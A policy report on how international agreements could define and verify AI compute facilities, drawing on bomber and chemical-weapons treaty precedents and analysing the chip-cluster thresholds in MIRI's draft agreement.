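# Defining and Verifying Categories of AI Compute Facilities

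## AI compute facilities and what a monitoring agreement asks of them

An AI compute facility is a site, building or part of a building that houses chips for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running a model, called inference, is the computation that answers users' requests. Both need many specialized chips, which companies keep in data centers. These buildings supply computers with electricity, cooling and network connections.

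States that want to limit or monitor AI development may start with AI compute facilities, because the chips occupy a particular place, draw a great deal of power and give off heat, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. An agreement on AI computing has to define which facilities it covers, which is difficult because the same chips can serve many purposes and the parties may not trust each other. A verifier, which may be a state, an international body or an independent group, has to be able to use the definition to check whether a facility belongs to the category claimed for it. Verifiers from rival states should be able to reach the same answer about the same facility.

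### From the campus to the chip

The largest AI data centers are campuses, each a single plot of land with several buildings and its own electrical and cooling plant. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives figures for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. The site covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers). Construction and computing equipment cost about $32 billion, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. The developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts of power two years after breaking ground, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that Seattle uses on average.

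Each building on a campus contains one or more data halls, large rooms with rows of racks. A rack is a metal cabinet that holds servers, the individual computers, and each server carries several chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which Epoch AI treats as the industry-standard rack, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computation, and 36 general-purpose processors. It stands a little over two meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes.

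These figures suggest that computers occupy very little of a campus. One gigawatt could run at most about 10,000 such racks, and fewer in practice because cooling also takes power. Side by side, 10,000 racks would cover about 5,000 square meters, less than 0.2 percent of the Abilene site. The rest is aisles, walls, machinery, roads and open ground.

Most of the machinery delivers power or removes heat. Companies connect data centers to the public grid, build power plants beside them, or do both. The Abilene campus starts on its own natural gas generators and adds a grid connection as it grows. Backup generators, usually diesel, cover interruptions. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. However, a power plant in a company's plans does not always supply the data center. Microsoft's plans for its Mount Pleasant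 data center include a 250-megawatt solar project meant to offset the natural gas that powers the site.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a loop of water. The water flows out of the data hall to a chiller, a machine that works like a large refrigerator. Some chillers transfer the heat to a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates. Others draw outside air across their coils and lose far less water.

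Within the network, very fast links join the chips in each rack, other cables join the racks to each other, and fiber-optic lines connect the building to the outside world. Power constrains the choice of site more than these outside lines do, so an AI data center can be far from any large city. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes only about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a language model may need 10 seconds to write a long answer.

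### What may separate an AI data center from an ordinary one

An ordinary cloud data center hosts websites, stores files and rents general-purpose computing to businesses. Like an AI compute facility, it has data halls, racks, backup generators and a large electricity supply. The two differ mainly in four features, and most of the evidence for these is inside the building.

Of the differences between AI and ordinary facilities, the type of chip is the most closely related to what an AI agreement would cover, but it isn't visible from outside the building. Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors, whereas AI servers rely on GPUs or other chips designed for the same kind of arithmetic.

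Power density, the amount of power used in a given space, depends on the chips. Data centers that do not serve AI commonly use about 10 kilowatts per rack, according to Epoch AI, or roughly a tenth of what the Nvidia rack draws. The density of a single rack also has to be measured from inside the building. An outside observer who knows the building's total power and floor area can calculate its average density, but that average will be misleading if one hall is full of AI racks and the next is half empty.

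Dense computing equipment needs liquid cooling because fans and air conditioning cannot remove 100 kilowatts of heat from so small a volume. The plates and pipes are indoors, but they carry the heat to rows of chillers or cooling towers outside, which are the only large, visible counterpart to the equipment inside the building.

Fast links between servers matter most for training. A training run divides one computation among thousands of chips, which must continually exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave chips idle. Much of the work in an ordinary cloud data center is separate jobs for separate customers, which need less traffic between machines. The cables and switches that form these links are indoors and leave no obvious trace on the building's exterior.

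None of these features is unique to AI. Supercomputers for weather forecasting or physics can have GPUs, dense racks, liquid cooling and fast links, and older AI servers often used air cooling. A cloud company can also fill one hall with AI racks and the rest of the building with ordinary servers, so the definition of an AI compute facility has to allow for part of a building. Even a complete inventory of the equipment would not show what people use it for, because the same racks can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using a finished data center's computing power.

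### What a verifier does with a category

A verifier needs the category to check declared sites, look for undeclared ones, and decide which rules apply to each. These tasks draw on different evidence, and a definition that suits one may be useless for another.

Verification begins with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what facilities it has, where they are and what they contain. The verifier compares this statement with the site. Since the party has acknowledged the facility, it may also have agreed to let inspectors in. If so, the category can be defined by features inside the building, such as the number and type of chips.

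The search for undeclared sites has no such help. It depends at first on national technical means, which are a state's own methods of checking compliance remotely, such as satellites, without entering the other state's territory. If a category is defined only by chip type, an image analyst has nothing to look for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "national technical means" more broadly, for any method that requires little or no access granted by the suspected state. These include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. One of the paper's examples is a surge in GPU imports to a region far beyond what its declared facilities need, which would suggest that undeclared chips exist but would not show which building holds them.

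A monitoring agreement would sort facilities into categories to decide which rules apply to each. It might require small facilities only to register and large ones to accept regular visits. Wasil and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation that a verifier would have to detect: unauthorized data centers, which break a limit on the form, size, number or location of facilities, and unauthorized training runs, which may take place inside a legal data center. A facility's category is directly relevant to the first kind. It is only indirectly relevant to the second, because a verifier can use it to identify where training rules apply but not whether the operator obeys them. A category that is too broad would subject the data centers of banks and hospitals to inspection for no benefit, and one that is too narrow could leave large amounts of AI computing legally outside the rules.

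In an on-site inspection, inspectors enter a facility with the host state's consent and examine what is there. This gives the most direct evidence, and Wasil and colleagues list the size of a data center among the things it can establish. They also warn that states may regard inspections as intrusive, for reasons of privacy and sovereignty. Inspectors cannot visit every large building in a country, so remote methods have to narrow down which ones to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses satellite images to assess what states report and to plan its inspections.

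Whether all this could work for AI is still partly a matter of judgment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One scheme they describe would install verification hardware in data centers and set up another data center, checked by both sides, to run computations without revealing either side's secrets. These measures apply to sites the parties already know about. The parties would still have to agree on which buildings need the hardware and get some assurance that the list includes every important building.

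### Land cover and land use

Geographers distinguish between land cover and land use. Land cover is what physically covers the ground, such as bare soil, vegetation or buildings, and land use is what people do with the land. A satellite image records only land cover, so an analyst has to infer the use.

A large flat-roofed building beside a highway could be a warehouse, a factory or a data center. The land cover and the building's footprint (the area of ground it occupies) are the same in all three cases. Software that classifies satellite images would correctly label the spot "building" each time, but the verifier still wouldn't know whether the agreement applies. To tell the three apart, an analyst needs signs of equipment or activity. For example, long rows of loading docks suggest a warehouse, and long rows of chillers suggest a data center. These are still inferences, because some factories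 and cold stores also need heavy cooling.

Land cover and land use can also change separately. If an owner clears out a warehouse and installs racks, the land use changes but the roof stays the same. At a new campus, the cover changes first, as fields turn to bare soil and then to roofs long before any chips arrive. Building plans can change too. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, so a verifier who relied on the original plans could have counted about twice as many buildings as the company built. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days, so even an accurate map of land use can be out of date after four months.

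### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international agreement for categorizing and monitoring AI compute facilities appears to be in force. Researchers outside government have written proposals, including a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but governments have been discussing other topics.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Neither quoted passage mentions facilities, and the two are nearly identical except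 that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

The next exchange was due in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the two sides expected to compare practices for testing advanced models before release. In IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded, describing technical-level talks with nothing yet to announce. A week later the round had still not taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place.

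President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

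The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on September 29, is voluntary and deals with models and corporate oversight. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. The companies commit to internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. The quoted parts do not cover the location, size or equipment of data centers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers on the same occasion.

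Other measures address AI infrastructure without monitoring it. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The Antalya pledge, launched at the COP31 climate talks the same month, encourages data centers to be more efficient and more open about their environmental footprint. Eleven governments back it, but the United States and China do not (Discover Magazine, *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI*, 2026). The United States also acted alone on November 16, when its Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That restriction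 depends on who the customers are, which a verifier could not learn by looking at the building.

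## Choosing what a category rests on: purpose, capability or visible features

Whether the American limit on rented chips applies depends on who the customer is. Negotiators of a monitoring agreement could choose a different basis for each category. A purpose criterion is based on what the operator intends or claims to do. A capability criterion is based on what the facility could do, whatever the operator intends. An observable criterion is based on something a verifier can see, count or measure. The choice largely determines how much the parties have to trust each other's claims.

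### One site under each criterion

A building with 200 of the Nvidia racks described earlier would hold 14,400 GPUs, connected by fast links, and draw more than 20 megawatts. Its owner could rent the machines to a national weather service for simulations and declare that use, but the same machines could train a language model or answer users' questions.

If the category covers facilities "for training AI models", the site falls outside it. Most people would want this result, since an AI agreement isn't meant to restrict weather forecasting. But the classification is correct only as long as the owner's account is true. If the contract ended and an AI company rented the racks the next day, the site would enter the category without any physical change. A rival state would have to learn this from the owner, the customer or their records.

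Under a capability criterion, the site is in the category from the day the racks are running, because 14,400 linked GPUs can train a model. The owner's intentions no longer matter, but the weather service becomes subject to rules written for AI companies. The parties would also have to decide how much modification the word "could" allows for. If the owner had installed the same racks without fast links, to serve users, the site could not run one large training computation efficiently until a crew added cables and switches.

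A criterion based on visible features might cover any building with more than a certain amount of outdoor cooling equipment. Two analysts from rival states looking at the same satellite image would probably count the same number of chillers and agree on whether the site belongs in the category. But they would both wrongly include a building full of ordinary servers with the same cooling load, and both wrongly leave out an AI facility that gets its chilled water from a neighbor's plant.

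Negotiators can define a category by capability and then name the visible features that count as evidence of it. The United States and the Soviet Union did roughly this with bombers.

### How the bomber treaties drew the line

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II) in 1979, but it never entered into force. The treaty limited the number of heavy bombers on each side, so it had to define which airplanes counted as heavy bombers. This was difficult because the same airframe can carry nuclear weapons across an ocean, refuel other airplanes or hunt submarines.

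*SALT II Text*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the treaty and the agreed statements that interpret it, first defines heavy bombers by name: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types. For future airplanes the parties used capability, counting any type that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission as well as the listed ones or better. They left the tests for this capability to a standing commission of the two sides. They also counted any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers.

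Every airplane of a covered type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it "cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber". The parties defined these as differences in observable features that indicate whether an airplane can perform that mission, and required that they be verifiable by national technical means. The lack of a bomb bay might have qualified, but different paint would not have, because a repainted bomber can still drop bombs. The owner had to show what the airplane could not do, so showing that the air force currently flew it as a tanker would not have helped.

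The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev airplanes that really were tankers but apparently lacked such differences. It agreed to add the differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. So the parties could require an owner to create a difference where none existed.

The parties were not entirely consistent. They exempted the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, by name and stated that this set no precedent for future types. They also accepted a weaker test for separating current heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not. The difference had to be externally observable, but it did not have to be related to function.

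The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 used the word "distinguishable" instead. Its annex of definitions, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines the word as different on the basis of all the functional and external differences that national technical means, such as satellites, can observe. Where those observations may be inconclusive "in the opinion of the inspecting Party", differences visible during an inspection are used instead. The inspecting party, rather than the owner, therefore decides whether remote observation is enough.

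START also classed a type of bomber as heavy if any airplane of that type had a range of more than 8,000 kilometers or was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles. The annex defines range as the greatest distance an airplane can fly without refueling, starting with full fuel tanks and carrying 7,500 kilograms of weapons. Range is a capability, and analysts cannot measure it directly from a photograph. The parties therefore added a presumption based on planform area (roughly, the area of the airplane's outline seen from overhead), which analysts can measure from above. An undeclared bomber with a planform area of more than 310 square meters counted as heavy until its owner satisfied the other party that it met neither criterion.

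Purpose still mattered for some exceptions. The annex exempted bombers equipped and configured exclusively for maritime operations, provided that they carried no long-range nuclear cruise missiles and were not versions of a bomber that already counted. Separately, the Soviet Union gave written assurances that its 37 Bear D airplanes had only maritime equipment. The United States did not have to rely on these assurances alone. According to a summary of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), they came with exhibitions, at which the United States could examine the airplanes, and with restrictions on where the airplanes could be based.

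The US State Department's *START Treaty* resolved any remaining doubt against the weapon's owner. Under Article III, if one heavy bomber was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all heavy bombers of its type counted as equipped for them, except those that were not and could be distinguished from those that were. A long-range cruise missile that could not be distinguished from a nuclear one also counted as nuclear.

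New START, the successor treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept the idea and added physical separation. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, the parties must keep nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type distinguishable and show each other the differences at exhibitions. They may not keep both kinds at the same air base unless they agree otherwise.

### Counting rules and the errors they accept

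An airplane's shape may show that it is a heavy bomber but not how many weapons it carries. The treaties therefore used counting rules, which assign a fixed number of weapons to every item of a type so that nobody has to inspect each one.

In *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress, Lowenthal (1982) explains how the reasoning applied to missiles. The United States had argued that the number of warheads on a missile could not be determined once it was in its silo, so each missile should count as carrying the largest number with which its owner had tested that type. The alternative was to inspect the missiles themselves repeatedly. Lowenthal thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse this, and that the United States might too.

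The rule could greatly overcount warheads. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, reportedly with three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. Because it had tested the type with seven, a strict rule would have counted 3,850. Lowenthal also pointed out that the rule creates an unwelcome incentive to load all seven warheads, since each missile would count as carrying seven under the treaty in any case.

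The START negotiators settled on round numbers for bombers. The first 150 American heavy bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each. Each additional bomber of this type counted as the number of cruise missiles it was actually equipped to carry. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead.

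New START changed the counting rules for both missiles and bombers. For missiles, the parties declared the actual number of warheads and let inspectors check it. Each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, though American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 weapons each. When the White House announced the treaty, Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, criticized the bomber rule as "fake". He calculated that applying it to the forces of the time would leave about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. According to US officials, the United States had wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but Russia did not want inspectors in the weapons bunkers at its bomber bases.

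Whether the rule of one warhead per bomber counts too many warheads or too few depends on what "deployed" means. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) notes that neither country was keeping nuclear weapons on board its bombers, so the rule counts too many if only loaded weapons are deployed. It counts far too few if weapons stored at bomber bases are deployed as well. FAS's *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* gives an example of overcounting under the first definition. Russia's official total was 1,648 deployed warheads, but only about 1,590 were on missiles, and the bomber rule added the rest.

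Kristensen asked why, if the number had to be arbitrary, the parties had not chosen ten or twelve. The question seems fair, and the earlier START treaty might be an example of a more careful choice. START limited each bomber to between 16 and 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's critical study, *An Independent Assessment of New START*. A bomber counted as eight or ten could therefore carry at most about twice that number. New START dropped the limit, so a party could add any number of weapons to a bomber without changing the count.

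The parties accepted these errors to get a number that both could calculate. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension its text allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

An agreement on AI compute facilities could similarly assign a fixed computing capacity to each rack of a known model, or to each megawatt of power, so that inspectors would not have to test every machine. The parties would need to know roughly how far these figures could be from the true capacity, and in which direction. They should also expect owners to adapt to the counting rule. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted the weapons stored at bomber bases. According to Kristensen, it moved large numbers of them to central storage elsewhere, which lowered the count without destroying any weapons.

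### A ban by purpose, with declarations by quantity

Chemicals are harder to sort than bombers because a chemical that can kill people may also be an ingredient in a medicine or a pesticide. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bases its definition mainly on purpose. According to the text on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the convention permits. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

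A test of intention alone would be nearly impossible to check, so the drafters made the exception hold only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A state that claims to be doing medical research with many tonnes of nerve agent fails this condition, and inspectors can establish that without determining the state's intentions.

The convention's rule on riot control agents, such as tear gas, has no such support. States may not use these agents "as a method of warfare" (quoted from NTI's copy of the convention), although police may use the same substances at home. The category depends entirely on use, so inspectors cannot determine it by examining a canister in a warehouse.

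Whether a state must declare a factory under the convention depends on lists of chemicals and on quantities, not on the factory's purpose. The UK government's guidance for companies facing inspection (2016) describes three lists, called schedules, which sort chemicals roughly by their relevance to chemical warfare and their commercial use. States may also have to declare plants that make other organic chemicals, because versatile equipment makes these plants relevant for what they are capable of, even though they have done nothing suspicious.

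According to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of these unlisted chemicals in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes of a single chemical at one plant if that chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Stricter triggers apply to more dangerous substances. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), states that a plant making chemicals from the second schedule will receive an initial inspection if it makes more than 10 tonnes, 1 tonne or 10 kilograms a year, depending on the chemical's group.

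The convention separates what it forbids from what a state must declare. The ban covers any toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, while the duty to declare depends on facts that a company can find in its records and an inspector can check. A plant making 250 tonnes of an ordinary solvent must be declared, but this doesn't imply that its owner has done anything wrong.

An AI agreement could follow the same division. It might regulate conduct by forbidding certain training runs, and separately require owners to declare every facility with more than a certain amount of equipment. The weather service's site would then be listed without being under suspicion. Basing declarations on purpose would work less well, because an owner who meant to break the rules would decide whether the site had to be declared.

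### A checklist for criteria

The treaties suggest five properties that a good criterion should have.

1. It is tied to function. The facility should need the feature in order to do what the agreement is concerned with. Otherwise an owner can remove the feature and carry on as before, which is why SALT II generally required differences related to function.

2. Verifiers can observe it by the means they actually have. They have fewer means in a search than at a declared site. The bomber count in New START went wrong at this point, because the real number was in bunkers that Russia would not open.

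3. It is costly to alter. A change should take time and money, and preferably leave traces. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had this in mind for former weapons plants converted to peaceful production, which must be no easier to convert back than any ordinary chemical plant.

4. It is stable as technology changes. A list of names is easy to apply and soon goes out of date, so SALT II combined its list with a test for future types.

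5. It is clear near the threshold. START's range limit would have been useless without a stated weapons load, because an airplane flies farther when it carries less. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a plant's production capacity with similar care, as the output shown in test runs or, where that figure is missing, the output calculated from the design.

Few features will have all five. The following table applies the list to the imagined site. The entries are rough judgments, and some will change with the facility's design.

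| Feature | Tied to function | Observable | Costly to alter | Stable | Clear near threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Yes, if true | No | No | Yes | Not when uses are mixed |
| Building shell | Weakly | Yes, remotely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooling and power equipment | Yes, but for any dense computing | Mostly, remotely | Yes | Partly, as chips do more per watt | Partly |
| Chips and the links between them | Yes | Only indoors | Partly | No, as chips improve | Yes, after a count |

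No feature does well in every column, though a treaty can combine features so that one makes up for the weakness of another.

### Where the comparison with bombers breaks down

START's presumption about planform area worked because an airplane needs a lot of fuel, and wings large enough to lift it, to fly 8,000 kilometers with 7,500 kilograms of weapons. A small airplane cannot do this, so size is a reasonable first test of range.

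A data hall's shell constrains its contents much less. Placed side by side, the 200 racks in the example would cover only about 100 square meters of floor, and even with generous aisles and machinery they would fit into a corner of an ordinary warehouse. A rule that presumes every building above a certain size is an AI compute facility would therefore either miss this site or need a threshold so low that it also covered a great many shops, schools and factories.

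Chemical factories can also look alike from outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, in a copy on the FAS website, separates "specialized" buildings from "standard" ones. A building is specialized if it has features that distinguish it from buildings in the lawful chemical industry, or if it contains specialized equipment set up for production or filling. A plain building can therefore be specialized because of the machinery inside, which makes it a closer model for a data hall than a bomber is.

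Power and heat constrain a data hall somewhat as wings constrain a bomber. A building that can receive only two megawatts cannot run the 200 racks, which need more than 20, whatever its owner intends. This limit comes close to a functionally related observable difference in the SALT II sense. However, it is more useful for ruling sites out than for identifying them, because a 20-megawatt supply is consistent with an AI facility, a large hall of ordinary servers, or some factories.

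The bomber treaties also relied on types, so once the parties had agreed what a B-52 could do, their agreement covered every B-52. Data centers do not come in types like this, since a developer can put up two identical buildings and rent them to customers with entirely different equipment. Racks and chips do come in standard models, so a counting rule by type would have to apply to them, and someone would have to go inside to see which models were there.

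Converting a data center is also easier to miss than converting a bomber. Under START, a converted bomber counted in its new category once it had left the workshop or, in some cases, once inspectors had checked the work. Switching a data center from weather simulation to AI training may require only different software. The GPUs can be the same for both uses, just as tear gas is the same substance whether the police or an army has it.

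Finally, counting doubtful cases against the owner imposed little burden when the objects were a few hundred military airplanes belonging to the parties themselves. Data centers are far more numerous, and most are privately owned. If every building that might be an AI compute facility counted as one until its owner proved otherwise, most of the burden would fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI. The presumption is still useful, but it should apply only above a fairly high level of electrical power, where few other uses are plausible.

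All this points to defining the category by capability, such as a certain quantity of linked AI chips in one place, and using visible power and cooling equipment to identify sites for inquiry. A site with that equipment would be presumed to belong to the category. As with large bombers under START, the owner could rebut the presumption, here by letting inspectors see what is inside. Purpose would matter for the rules on conduct, and perhaps for lighter treatment of sites that accept closer checks.

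The parties would also have to separate what a verifier finds from what the treaty does about it. When the evidence does not settle a site's category, an honest verifier records it as undetermined. START in effect counted an item when there was doubt, which suited a treaty that needed totals. An AI agreement could instead make undetermined sites subject to inspection without counting them as violations. The weather service's building would be in the category under such a definition, and its owner would have to declare it and admit inspectors, but would not have to prove that nobody will ever train a model there, which no inspection could establish.

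## Writing the definition: units, thresholds and boundaries

MIRI's draft agreement, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a definition based on a quantity of linked AI chips. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs. Each party would keep every "covered chip cluster" on its territory in a declared facility, where the other parties could monitor the chips. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study, but the wording is detailed enough to test clause by clause.

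### The covered chip cluster, clause by clause

In the 2025 text, a covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total computing capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A revision in April 2026 added a limit on memory.

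Scher and colleagues give examples that meet the definition, including one GB200 NVL72 rack, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, and every supercomputer. Two of those servers would not count, because they hold exactly 16 H100s and the definition requires more than 16.

The table shows what a verifier would need in order to apply each clause.

| Clause | Visible from outside | Checkable on site | Depends on knowledge of use |
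|---|---|---|---|
| Chips "designed primarily for AI" | No | Partly, from the chip model | No, but on the designer's purpose |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Not at this size | Yes, by counting chips of each model | No |
| Physically co-located | Only as far as the building | Yes, once the parties define the term | No |
| Links above 25 Gbit/s | No | Yes, from ports and cables | Only if the clause means actual traffic |
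| "Networked to perform workloads together" | No | Partly, since cables show what is possible | Yes |
| More than 1,280 GB of memory (added in 2026) | No | Yes, from the chip models | No |

Inspectors can check almost everything in the definition on site but very little of it from outside, so the definition suits declared facilities. A search for undeclared facilities would need other criteria.

The phrase "designed primarily for AI" is a purpose criterion that depends on the chip designer's purpose, not the operator's. Inspectors cannot observe that purpose directly, though they can read a chip's model number. Scher and colleagues also include hardware that was not designed for AI but "can be effectively repurposed", which is a capability criterion and could be very broad. They accept in their notes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and rely instead on total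 capacity. Chips need monitoring if they could be configured to train or run AI and their total capacity exceeds the threshold.

Two inspectors could still disagree over what "could be configured" means. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex, and the simplest annex would probably be a list of chip models with an agreed rating for each. Like the SALT II list of bombers, this list would also need a test for future models.

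The clause about chips "networked to perform workloads together" is harder to fix. It can apply to chips in different cities that communicate over ordinary internet connections. An inspector who finds a few servers and a broadband line can tell that the servers could be part of a larger computation, but would need logs, software or testimony to show that they are, and possibly access to the other sites too.

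The 25 Gbit/s limit avoids this problem by setting a number. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so private individuals would not exceed it by accident. An inspector can read the rated speed of each port. However, the limit applies to the sum of bandwidth between servers, and it is unclear whether that sum covers the whole network. If it does, 300 offices with 0.1 Gbit/s connections would exceed the limit, although no two could exchange data faster than many households can.

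### Counting in H100-equivalents

Computing capacity is a rate, usually given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). It depends on the format, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit format.

Scher and colleagues rate the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit format. Nvidia's data sheet gives 1,979 TFLOP/s, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that saves work when many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that Nvidia's usual figures are double what applies to most uses. An inspector who used the data sheet's figure would overestimate the chips' computing capacity for those uses by a factor of two.

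Sixteen chips at 990 TFLOP/s make 15,840 TFLOP/s, which is the threshold for a cluster. The draft also states the threshold in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that combines speed with the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in 16-bit format, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440.

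The figure 15,840 is therefore both the speed of sixteen chips in TFLOP/s and the TPP of one chip. The two match by coincidence, because the threshold is 16 chips and the format has 16 bits. Confusing them would change the agreement drastically. A second H100 would be enough to cross a cluster limit of 15,840 TPP, while a limit of 253,440 TFLOP/s would let an owner have 256 chips without declaring them.

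TPP is useful because it is nearly the same for an H100 in either format, since halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed. This may not be true of other chips, and the definition doesn't specify which format to use when the results differ. For training runs, the draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. The parties could adopt the same rule for chips.

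Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents but bases them on 8-bit performance, dividing a site's total by 1,979 TFLOP/s. The two methods give the same count for H100s but can differ for other chips. Twenty chips that each run at 990 TFLOP/s in both formats are 20 H100-equivalents under MIRI's definition, which is above the threshold, but only about 10 under Epoch AI's, which is below it. If a treaty used the term without naming the format, its parties could disagree about which side of the threshold such a site falls on.

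### Why sixteen

The threshold for clusters comes from the limits on training. The draft would require monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s work in 8-bit format at half their maximum speed, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in total. At that rate, a training run would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the prohibited level in two years. An undeclared cluster could do small experiments but would be impractically slow for a prohibited run.

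The threshold also reflects cost, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academic groups would have to register. In the version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a footnote to *Article II* points out that 16 is twice the number the book had called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to fall to eight, which would double the training times above. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

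They also suggest lowering the threshold in stages. Parties might declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give verifiers time to improve their methods, but also give a state more time to hide chips.

### The memory limit of April 2026

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes "a sort of loophole" in the 2025 definition. Developers have learned to train one model at many separate sites. Each site works on its own copy for a while before the sites combine their results, so they need much less communication than chips in a single data center. A developer could therefore keep every site below 16 H100-equivalents and connect them over ordinary internet lines. The agreement's clause about chips networked to work together already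 prohibited this, but the owner of a discovered site could deny that it was part of a larger network, and the verifier might be unable to prove otherwise.

MIRI's answer was a limit that an inspector can check at a single site. Since April 9, 2026, its definition has also covered any cluster with more accelerator memory (the memory attached to its AI chips) than 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes (GB) each, or 1,280 GB in total. Memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and under the old definition an owner could use them to train much larger models without registering.

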